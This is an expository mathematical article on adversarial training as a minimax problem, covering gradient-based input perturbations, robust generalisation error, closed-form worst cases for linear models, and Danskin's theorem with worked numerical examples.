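# Adversarial training as a minimax problem: robust generalisation error in linear and linear-attention models

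## The minimax problem and the errors it is judged by

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do less damage to its predictions. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training minimises the average loss when each example is replaced by the nearby version on which the model does worst. Engineers use the method mainly on image classifiers built from deep neural networks. Researchers have developed its mathematical theory mainly for much simpler models: linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the input's entries, and, since 2025, linear attention, a simplified version of the attention layer in transformers. They study how large the error under attack will be on unseen data, how many examples it takes to reduce that error, and how much the protection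 reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### From an adversarial example to a training problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Even linear models are vulnerable to them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fitted a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, in whichever direction made the model more likely to be wrong. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much. A linear model's score is a sum over all the pixels, so hundreds of small changes that push the score the same way add up to a large one.

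Let $x$ be an input, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $y$ its label, which is $+1$ or $-1$ in a two-class problem and a real number in regression. The model has weights $w$, which are fitted to $n$ training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. A linear model has one weight per input entry and computes the score $w\cdot x$. As a classifier, it predicts the sign of that score. The adversary adds a vector $\delta$ to $x$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. The perturbation set is the set of all $\delta$ the adversary may use. It is nearly always a ball, the set of all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius.

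The choice of norm matters as much as the radius $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, every pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, which is Euclidean length, a large change in one pixel value leaves less room for changes in the rest. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, has $d=3{,}072$ numbers per image, and its usual $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d\approx 1.74$, while the usual $\ell_2$ radius for the same images is only 0.5.

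Write $\ell(w;x,y)$ for the loss of the model with weights $w$ on the example $(x,y)$. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_w\ \hat R_\varepsilon(w),\qquad \hat R_\varepsilon(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(w;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

This minimax problem takes a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. The adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each example after the weights are set, so it knows the model it attacks.

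The formulation became standard through Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the objective with an expectation over the distribution $P$ that the data come from:

$$\min_w\ R_\varepsilon(w),\qquad R_\varepsilon(w)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The two displays look similar, but computing the second requires knowing $P$. Training uses the first, although the second is what matters to whoever deploys the model.

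Robust optimisation finds the decision with the best worst-case outcome when some of the numbers in a problem are uncertain within a known set. In adversarial training, the uncertain numbers are the inputs. Statisticians studied robust versions of the lasso and of support vector machines, two standard linear methods, before adversarial examples in neural networks drew attention.

Goodfellow and colleagues brought a fast version of the idea to neural networks. Their training loss weighted the original example and a perturbed one equally. The perturbed example, $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$, requires computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input only once. They called this way of perturbing inputs the fast gradient sign method, and they already described the training procedure as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.25$,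 it cut a network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network with random noise of the same size instead, and the error was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in the score, so training on them does little to prepare a model for changes that do not cancel.

### Projected gradient descent

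For a neural network, no formula gives the inner maximum, because the loss depends on $\delta$ in a complicated way and can have many local maxima. Madry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending on its negative. For one training example, the current weights and an $\ell_\infty$ ball, PGD works as follows.

The search starts from some $\delta$ inside the ball, often a random one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at $x+\delta$, tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger. Every pixel moves a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. Then comes the projection, $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which puts any entry of $\delta$ that has gone past $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ back at that limit:

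$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y))\big).$$

The search repeats this for a fixed number of steps. With $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.04$, if a pixel's perturbation starts at zero and its gradient stays positive, the perturbation goes to 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, which the projection reduces to 0.10. In a network the gradient may change sign between steps, and later steps then reverse the perturbation's direction. The fast gradient sign method cannot do this because it takes a single large step. It is PGD with one iteration, $\alpha=\varepsilon$ and a start at zero.

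After the search, training holds the perturbations fixed and updates $w$ by one gradient step on the perturbed examples. The new weights are vulnerable to different perturbations, so the search begins again on the next batch. With $K$ search steps, each weight update needs $K+1$ gradient computations, whereas ordinary training needs one.

The update holds the perturbation fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on $w$. Madry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, a result on the derivatives of maxima, to justify this. However, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that a step based on one worst-case perturbation can raise the robust loss.

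A second approximation is that PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the most damaging one, so the loss it reaches is never above the true inner maximum. Training therefore minimises an underestimate of $\hat R_\varepsilon$, and testing with PGD can overestimate accuracy under attack but not underestimate it. Madry and colleagues found experimental evidence that the underestimate of the loss is small, since searches from different random starts ended at similar losses. They proposed security against "first-order" adversaries, which use only gradients of the loss, as a natural guarantee to aim for.

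Their paper stated a precise goal, offered a practical method, and reported experiments in which networks became much harder to attack. If $R_\varepsilon(w)$ is small, then few inputs have any allowed perturbation with a large loss, whatever algorithm an attacker uses to look for one. But the paper does not prove a bound on $R_\varepsilon$ for a trained network. It neither proves that PGD solves the training problem nor bounds how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training set.

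### Standard error, robust error, gap and excess

A model's standard error, $R_0(w)$, is its expected loss on new, unaltered inputs. Papers use "robust generalisation error", or a similar term, for three different quantities.

One error is $R_\varepsilon(w)$, the expected worst-case loss on new data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define it for classification as the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong, and call it the robust classification error. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, call it the adversarial expected risk. From here on, "robust generalisation error" means $R_\varepsilon(w)$. It is never smaller than the standard error, because $\delta=0$ is always an allowed perturbation, and it never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows.

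The robust generalisation gap, $R_\varepsilon(w)-\hat R_\varepsilon(w)$, is the robust error on new data minus the robust error on the training sample. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses "generalization error" for a difference of this kind. This usage is common in learning theory and regularly causes misreadings.

Excess robust error is $R_\varepsilon(w)$ minus the lowest robust error that any predictor, or any predictor in a stated class, could reach. That lowest value may be well above zero even when the standard error can be zero. Suppose two classes are equally common, with all inputs of one at the point 0 on a line and all inputs of the other at 1. A classifier can then have zero standard error. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, however, the adversary can move an input of either class to 0.5, and any label a classifier gives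 that point is wrong for one of the classes. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 50%. A classifier that reaches 50% has zero excess robust error, and more data would not improve it.

Some invented error rates show how far the quantities can diverge. Suppose the best linear classifier has a robust error of 25%, and the robust Bayes classifier, which is the best classifier of any kind when the data distribution is known, has a robust error of 20%. Training produces the following two linear classifiers.

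| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error on the training sample | 10% | 38% |
| Robust generalisation error | 30% | 40% |
| Robust generalisation gap | 20 points | 2 points |
| Excess over the best linear classifier | 5 points | 15 points |
| Excess over the robust Bayes classifier | 10 points | 20 points |

Classifier B is the worse classifier, but its gap is tiny because it does about as badly on the training sample as on new data. A model can therefore have a provably small gap and still have poor robustness. Predicting how it will perform also requires knowing its training error.

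There is a link between gap and excess all the same. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that minimise the training objective and $w^*$ the weights in the same class that minimise $R_\varepsilon$. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w)-R_\varepsilon(w^*)=\big[R_\varepsilon(\hat w)-\hat R_\varepsilon(\hat w)\big]+\big[\hat R_\varepsilon(\hat w)-\hat R_\varepsilon(w^*)\big]+\big[\hat R_\varepsilon(w^*)-R_\varepsilon(w^*)\big].$$

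The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat w$ minimises $\hat R_\varepsilon$. If training error and population error differ by at most $t$ for every model in the class, the excess is at most $2t$. This is why bounds based on the complexity of a model class are designed to control the difference for all its members at once. However, a small excess does not imply a small gap. Suppose classifier A is the minimiser and the best linear classifier errs on 25% of the perturbed training sample, the same as its population error. The three brackets are then 20, −15 and 0 points, so the gap is 20 points but the excess is only 5.

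### The gap on CIFAR-10

The theory started from a large gap that experimenters had observed between training and test accuracy under attack. For a residual network (a common type of deep image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Madry and colleagues, Yin and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 96% on perturbed training images and 47% on perturbed test images, a gap of 49 points. Schmidt and colleagues ran the experiment themselves and got much the same result. On MNIST, however, they found that accuracy under attack was around 90% and that training and test accuracy stayed close.

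The network's 96% accuracy on perturbed training images suggests that the optimiser solved the minimax problem, at least as far as PGD can measure. The network also learned the task, since it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. But its resistance to attack did not carry over to new images, even though image classifiers of this kind seldom overfit much in ordinary training. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 might be too small for robust training, whatever the algorithm. Yin and colleagues asked whether a class of models becomes effectively more complex once an adversary can perturb its inputs.

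Those figures are now out of date. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at the same radius of 8/255. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images, which is consistent with the suspicion about the size of the dataset. But the network is also much larger than those of 2018, so this comparison can't separate the effects of data and network size.

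The leaderboard also shows how a weak search for adversarial perturbations overstates a model's robustness. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods, under which the network of Madry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different model as the most robust, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. Another attack lowers that model's accuracy to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks it second.

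Robust models also still have lower standard accuracy. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks. For the 41 models in the $\ell_\infty$ track whose exact architecture has a published ordinary accuracy, the robust version was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

### Two meanings of "minimax"

Statisticians used the word "minimax" long before adversarial training existed, and in a different sense. Fix a family $\mathcal P$ of data distributions, and let $\hat w$ now stand for any procedure at all that turns $n$ examples into weights. The minimax excess error is

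$$\inf_{\hat w}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E\Big[R^P_\varepsilon(\hat w)-\inf_{w}R^P_\varepsilon(w)\Big],$$

where the superscript marks the distribution on which the error is taken and the expectation is over the training sample. The speed at which this falls as $n$ grows is the minimax rate. Here the maximum runs over data distributions and the minimum over learning procedures. Perturbations of individual inputs enter only through $R_\varepsilon$, and with $\varepsilon=0$ the definition makes perfect sense without any adversary.

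A minimax problem is an optimisation problem solved on a given training set, whereas a minimax rate describes how hard a whole family of learning problems is. The two terms can appear together, as in the question of whether the solution of the minimax problem attains the minimax rate. The main lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues belongs with the second, statistical sense because it applies to every learning algorithm, not only adversarial training.

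Tu and colleagues use the word in yet another way, closer to the training problem. They let the adversary replace the data distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of it. This distance measures how far probability mass has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ produces one of these distributions, so the worst case over all of them is an upper bound on the robust generalisation error. The bound can be loose, because a limit on the average distance lets the adversary move a few inputs very far and leave the others where they are.

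### Why theorists turn to linear models

In 2018 Yin and colleagues described two questions as wide open for deep networks: how to solve the training problem efficiently, and how the trained model's worst-case error behaves on new data. The two are hard to study together because, when a network does badly under attack, we cannot tell from a test score whether the inner search missed the worst perturbation, the outer search got stuck at poor weights, or there was too little data.

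Linear models remove much of this confusion. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, note that in the minimax problem for linear classifiers, the inner maximum has an exact formula for the common decreasing losses, so PGD is unnecessary. The problem becomes an ordinary minimisation over $w$. With a convex loss such as the logistic, this minimisation is also convex, so every local minimum is global. If the data also follow a simple distribution, such as one Gaussian per class, one can calculate the robust error of a given $w$. Any remaining error comes from the limits of linear prediction or from having too few examples.

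The simplified models still show the interesting behaviour. Logistic regression on MNIST goes from 1.6% to 99% error under adversarial perturbation. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that for two Gaussian clouds and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, standard accuracy can fall, rise and fall again as the training radius grows, and the pattern depends on the ratio of $n$ to $d$.

Whether these results carry over to networks depends on whether they apply only to linear classifiers or to any learner. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a linear model cannot be constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, whereas a network with a hidden layer can at least represent such a function. A proof that every linear classifier fails on some problem therefore does not show that a network would fail too. Schmidt and colleagues give an example with nearly binary inputs,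 which roughly model MNIST's black and white pixels. Linear classifiers need far more data to be robust than to be accurate on this example, but rounding each input value to black or white first removes the difference. Their lower bound for Gaussian data, however, applies to any learner, so a deep network trained on the same few examples would also fail.

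## The worst perturbation of a linear model in closed form

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of a linear model from $w\cdot x$ to $w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$. The adversary chooses all $d$ coordinates of $\delta$, but they affect the loss only through $w\cdot\delta$. To find the worst perturbation, we need to know the range of values $w\cdot\delta$ can take and which of the resulting scores has the largest loss.

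The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is, by definition, the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over perturbations of norm at most 1. Multiplying $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$ multiplies $w\cdot\delta$ by $\varepsilon$, so at radius $\varepsilon$ the largest value is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If the ball contains $\delta$ it also contains $-\delta$, so the smallest value is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Shrinking $\delta$ gives everything in between. The adversary can thus reach exactly the scores in the interval

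$$\big[\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\ \ w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\big].$$

For an $\ell_2$ attack, $w\cdot\delta$ is at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a $\delta$ that points along $w$ reaches this limit. The dual norm is therefore $\|w\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the weights. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, entry $j$ adds at most $\varepsilon|w_j|$ to the score, reached when $\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. These sum to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use Hölder's inequality to cover every $\ell_p$ attack with $p\ge1$ in the same way, and the dual norm is then the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$.

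In high dimension, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can move the score much more than an $\ell_2$ attack with the same $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that if the weights have average magnitude $m$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack moves the score by $\varepsilon md$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. If the weights all have magnitude $m$, an $\ell_2$ attack moves it by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$.

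### The formulas for classification and regression

The usual classification losses depend on the score and the label only through the product $y(w\cdot x)$, and they decrease as it grows. Examples are the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$, the exponential loss $e^{-t}$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$, each taken at $t=y(w\cdot x)$. Write $g$ for any such loss. The adversary does best by making $y(w\cdot x)$ as small as possible, so

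$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} g\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=g\big(y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The quantity inside $g$ on the right is the robust margin. The perturbation that produces it is

$$\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\ \ \text{for }\ell_2,\qquad \delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\ \ \text{for }\ell_\infty.$$

Neither formula contains $x$, so in the MNIST experiment with 3s and 7s, the worst change is the same pattern for every 3 and the negative of that pattern for every 7. The fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, because the gradient with respect to the input points along $-yw$ everywhere in the ball.

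A positive robust margin means that no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label. A linear classifier's robust error rate is therefore the probability that a new example has a robust margin of zero or less, if we count a score of exactly zero as an error. For a correctly classified input, $y(w\cdot x)/\|w\|_*$ is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, measured in the attack's norm, and the robust margin is positive when this distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. Adding an intercept to the score does not change the penalty, because the adversary cannot change the intercept.

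In regression the adversary can do damage in either direction. Let $r=y-w\cdot x$ be the residual. The perturbation changes it to $r-w\cdot\delta$, and the adversary wants this as far from zero as possible. If $r$ is positive, it lowers the score, and if $r$ is negative, it raises it. Either way the absolute residual grows by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

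To obtain the worst perturbation, replace $y$ by $\mathrm{sign}(r)$ in the two formulas for $\delta$ above.

In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved that for any loss that is a convex, lower-semicontinuous function of the score, the worst case is at one of the two ends of the interval of reachable scores. This result covers both cases. Their proof uses convex duality, but in finite dimensions the result follows because a convex function on an interval is never higher in the middle than at the higher of its two ends.

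### A worked example

For $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(2,1)$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the score is $6-4=2$. The dual norm of $w$ is 5 for $\ell_2$ attacks and 7 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the adversary can move the score by up to 1 and 1.4, respectively.

| | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation for a margin loss | none | (−0.12, 0.16) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
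| Robust margin | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Logistic loss | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Worst perturbation for squared loss | none | (0.12, −0.16) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Squared loss | 1 | 4 | 5.76 |

The $\ell_\infty$ attack on the margin loss moves the input to $(1.8,1.2)$, where the score is $5.4-4.8=0.6$. With squared loss the perturbation has the opposite sign, because the model predicts 2 when the target is 1, and the adversary increases the error by raising the prediction to 3 or 3.4. If the model were used as a classifier, this change would make it even more confident in the correct class. The worst perturbation thus depends on the loss as well as on the model.

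At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the $\ell_2$ attack lowers the score by 2, to exactly zero, which is the decision boundary. The $\ell_\infty$ attack reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon=2/7\approx0.29$, and at $\varepsilon=0.4$ it lowers the score by 2.8, to −0.8, and flips the label. At equal radius the $\ell_\infty$ attack is always at least as strong, because its ball contains the $\ell_2$ ball. Comparing the norms at the same $\varepsilon$ therefore means little.

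### The outer problem is convex

Once the inner maximum is solved, only the minimisation over $w$ remains. Suppose the loss is a convex function of the score, as the squared, logistic, exponential and hinge losses are. For a fixed perturbation $\delta$, the score is linear in $w$, so the loss is convex in $w$. The robust loss is the maximum of these convex functions over all $\delta$ in the ball. This maximum is also convex, because a chord between two points on its graph lies on or above the corresponding chord of each function, and therefore on or above each function. Averaging over training examples preserves convexity, so $\hat R_\varepsilon(w)$ is convex.

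This argument also works without the closed form. For general losses, the robust loss is convex, or strongly convex, in the weights whenever the loss at each fixed perturbation is. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), which is about groups of agents that train together, relies on this result. Averaging over the data distribution preserves convexity. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, use this to find the best possible combinations of standard and robust error by minimising weighted sums of the two.

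With the closed form, ordinary software can train the model. Ribeiro and colleagues passed the squared-loss formula to CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex problems. The objective has kinks, for instance wherever a weight is zero under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but is still convex. The error rate jumps when a robust margin crosses zero and is not convex, so the guarantee that local minima are global applies to losses such as the logistic loss, but not to the number of mistakes.

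The closed form requires a score that is linear in the input, while the convexity argument requires one that is linear in the weights. A deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices together with nothing nonlinear between them, is linear in its input, so the closed form still holds with the product of the matrices in place of $w$. However, the training problem is no longer convex in the separate matrices.

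### Why the penalty sits inside the loss

Robust training looks like a familiar technique, regularisation, in which one adds a multiple of a norm of $w$ to the training loss to discourage large weights. For logistic regression under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, adversarial training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+\exp(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big),$$

while $\ell_1$ regularisation with coefficient $\lambda$ minimises

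$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+\exp(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out the difference between a penalty inside the loss and one outside it. In adversarial training, the penalty reduces the margin before the loss is applied. When the margin on an example is large enough, the logistic loss is nearly flat and the penalty barely changes it, whereas a penalty outside the loss does not shrink as the model fits better. The formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper multiplies the penalty by the label, which gives the right sign only for $y=+1$. The version above is correct for both classes.

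With the weights of the worked example and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the penalty is 1.4. It raises the logistic loss by 0.31 on the input $(2,1)$, whose score is 2, but by only about 0.00002 on the input $(4,0)$, whose score is 12. If the input $(-4,0)$ also has label $+1$, the model misclassifies it by a wide margin, and the penalty adds almost the full 1.4. An outside penalty with $\lambda=0.2$ would add 1.4 in all three cases. The inside penalty can never add more than 1.4, because the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1. Goodfellow and colleagues call $\ell_1$ weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training in this sense. They also warn that when a model underfits, adversarial training only makes the underfitting worse.

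The two penalties also differ in how they affect the length of $w$. If $w$ gives every training example a positive robust margin, doubling $w$ doubles both $y_i(w\cdot x_i)$ and the dual norm, so it doubles every robust margin and lowers the loss. The inside penalty therefore affects the direction of the weights but does not limit their size, and the adversarial objective for logistic loss has no minimiser at finite weights. The direction that gradient training settles on then needs separate analysis. An outside penalty does limit the size of the weights, because it eventually grows by more than the loss falls.

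Goodfellow and colleagues saw a practical consequence in neural networks on MNIST, where adversarial training worked well at $\varepsilon=0.25$ but an $\ell_1$ weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large. Training with that coefficient got stuck with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. They add that with more than two classes, weight decay also overestimates the adversary because it treats each class's score as if the adversary could perturb it separately, although a single $\delta$ can seldom align with the weight vectors of all the classes.

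For squared loss, expanding the formula gives $r^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. The last term is an ordinary penalty on the weights, but the middle term also grows with the size of the residual, so adversarial regression matches lasso or ridge regression only under further conditions.

### Danskin's theorem and the gradient at one worst case

PGD training holds the perturbation fixed when it updates the weights, and the usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s. Write $\phi(w)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(w;x+\delta,y)$ for the robust loss on one example, and let $S^*(w)$ be the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum at $w$. Suppose that the perturbation set is compact and that the gradient $\nabla_w\ell$ exists and is continuous in both $w$ and $\delta$. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $w$ moves in a direction $h$ is

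$$\phi'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(w)}\ h\cdot\nabla_w\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

If the worst perturbation is unique, the robust loss $\phi$ is differentiable at $w$, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Training on the worst example is then ordinary gradient descent on $\phi$.

Madry and colleagues claimed more, stating as a corollary that the negative of the gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for $\phi$ unless it is zero. They take $h$ to be the gradient at the chosen maximiser, find that $\phi$ increases in that direction at a rate of at least $\|h\|_2^2$, and conclude that it decreases in the opposite direction. This last step is valid for a differentiable function, but $\phi$ can have a kink at a point with several worst perturbations, and a function can rise in both directions from a kink. Other papers have also dropped the requirement that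 the maximiser be unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, quotes the theorem as an equality between the gradient of the maximum and the gradient at the maximiser, though it adds that PGD's inexact search puts the method outside the theorem anyway.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) raised the objection. Its counterexample to the corollary holds for any learning rate. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a very small example in the slides of a talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is $w\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst case is $|w|$. At $w=0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives the gradient 1, and a step in the opposite direction increases $|w|$.

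A gradient taken at a worst perturbation can also fail to give a descent direction at weights that can still be improved, unlike $w=0$ in that example, which is already the minimum. With squared loss, the same $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(2,1)$ and $\ell_2$ radius of 0.2, and the target changed to $y=2$, the model fits the unperturbed input exactly. The perturbations $(0.12,-0.16)$ and $(-0.12,0.16)$ are both worst perturbations, each with a loss of 1. Their gradients with respect to $w$ are $(4.24,1.68)$ and $(-3.76,-2.32)$, which point in nearly opposite directions. A step of size 0.01 against the first gradient lowers the loss on the first perturbation to 0.80 but raises it on the second to 1.21, and the robust loss is the larger of the two. A step against the second gradient also gives 1.21. Shorter steps don't help, because the robust loss starts to rise immediately.

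A descent direction still exists. Weighting the first gradient by 0.492 and the second by 0.508 gives $(0.176,-0.352)$, and a step of 0.01 against this combination lowers the robust loss to 0.998. Latorre and colleagues built their method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes how the method handles a set of maximisers that may be infinite. It takes a finite number of them and looks for the best combination of their gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

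The error in the corollary matters little for linear models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In this version, the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of the robust loss, meaning the slope of a flat surface that touches the loss at $w$ and never rises above it. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a short enough step brings the weights closer to every minimiser. In the example, the minimiser is $(0.8,0.4)$, and both of the steps that raised the loss to 1.21 shortened the distance to it from 4.919 to 4.916. Training on one worst perturbation at a time therefore still converges to the minimum robust loss, provided that a minimiser exists and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

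Neural networks have no such guarantee, since their loss is not convex in the weights. Madry and colleagues acknowledged two other gaps. Their networks contain units that make the loss not continuously differentiable at some points, and PGD finds only local maxima. They answered that training is unlikely to land exactly on those points, that a local maximum is a global maximum over some smaller perturbation set, and that the loss on perturbed examples fell consistently in their experiments.

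The evidence on whether ties matter for networks is mixed. Exact ties may be rare, but a step of finite length can overshoot a near-tie in the same way, and Cevher reports that perturbations found from different starting points stay well apart while reaching similar losses. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method increased robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers. PGD training still gave better results in the networks people usually train, which have batch normalisation and piecewise-linear (ReLU) activations, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Replacing the false corollary with a correct rule has therefore not yet produced a better way to train standard networks.

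### When ties occur in linear models

For a strictly decreasing margin loss under an $\ell_2$ attack, the worst perturbation is unique unless $w=0$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it is not unique if any weight is zero, because the adversary can change that entry of the input without affecting the score. With squared loss, it is also not unique when the residual is zero, because raising the prediction increases the loss as much as lowering it by the same amount.

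Weights drawn at random almost never meet these conditions, but trained weights often do. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training in regression produces sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. The minimiser $(0.8,0.4)$ above fits its one training example exactly, so its residual is zero.

### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

In the minimax problem, the adversary chooses its perturbations after seeing the learner's weights. If it had to choose first, the learner could pick weights to suit the perturbations. This order is never worse for the learner, so the max-min value is never larger than the min-max value. If the two values are equal, knowing the weights gives the adversary no advantage.

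With squared loss, the optimal loss can depend on who moves first. Take one training example in one dimension, $x=1$ and $y=1$, with $\varepsilon=0.5$. If the adversary moves second, the learner minimises $(|1-w|+0.5|w|)^2$. The best choice is $w=1$, where $\delta=0.5$ and $\delta=-0.5$ are equally harmful and the loss is 0.25. If the adversary moves first, the learner can reduce the loss to zero for any allowed $\delta$ by choosing $w=1/(1+\delta)$.

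The adversary can randomise to recover what it lost. It announces only the probability of each perturbation, then draws one after the learner has chosen $w$. If 0.5 and −0.5 are equally likely, the learner's best reply is $w=0.8$, with an expected loss of 0.2. If the adversary plays 0.5 with probability 1/4 and −0.5 with probability 3/4, the best reply is $w=1$ and the expected loss is 0.25, the same as when the adversary moved second. The gradients at $w=1$ are 1.5 and −0.5 for the two perturbations, and these are the probabilities that make their weighted sum zero. The probabilities act as the weights do in a combination of maximisers' gradients.

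By Sion's minimax theorem, the order of minimisation and maximisation does not matter if the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, and both choose from convex, compact sets. If the adversary picks a single $\delta$, the condition fails because squared loss is convex in $\delta$, not concave. If the adversary instead picks a probability distribution over the ball, the expected loss is linear in that distribution, and therefore concave. The distributions on a closed ball form a convex, compact set, and restricting the weights to a large closed ball makes their set compact too. The expected loss is still convex in $w$, so the theorem applies.

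The adversary does not need to randomise against a linear model with a differentiable, strictly decreasing convex margin loss. All worst perturbations of an example then give the same score, and their average is another worst perturbation with that score, so a single perturbation can replace any random mixture of them. If the training problem has a minimiser, there is a fixed perturbed copy of the training set on which ordinary training would reach the same minimum loss. The argument fails for neural networks because the loss is not convex in the weights. The learner would also have to randomise, over whole networks, for Sion's theorem to apply.

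## Adversarially trained regression as regularisation

With squared loss, the closed form of the inner maximum turns adversarial training into

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

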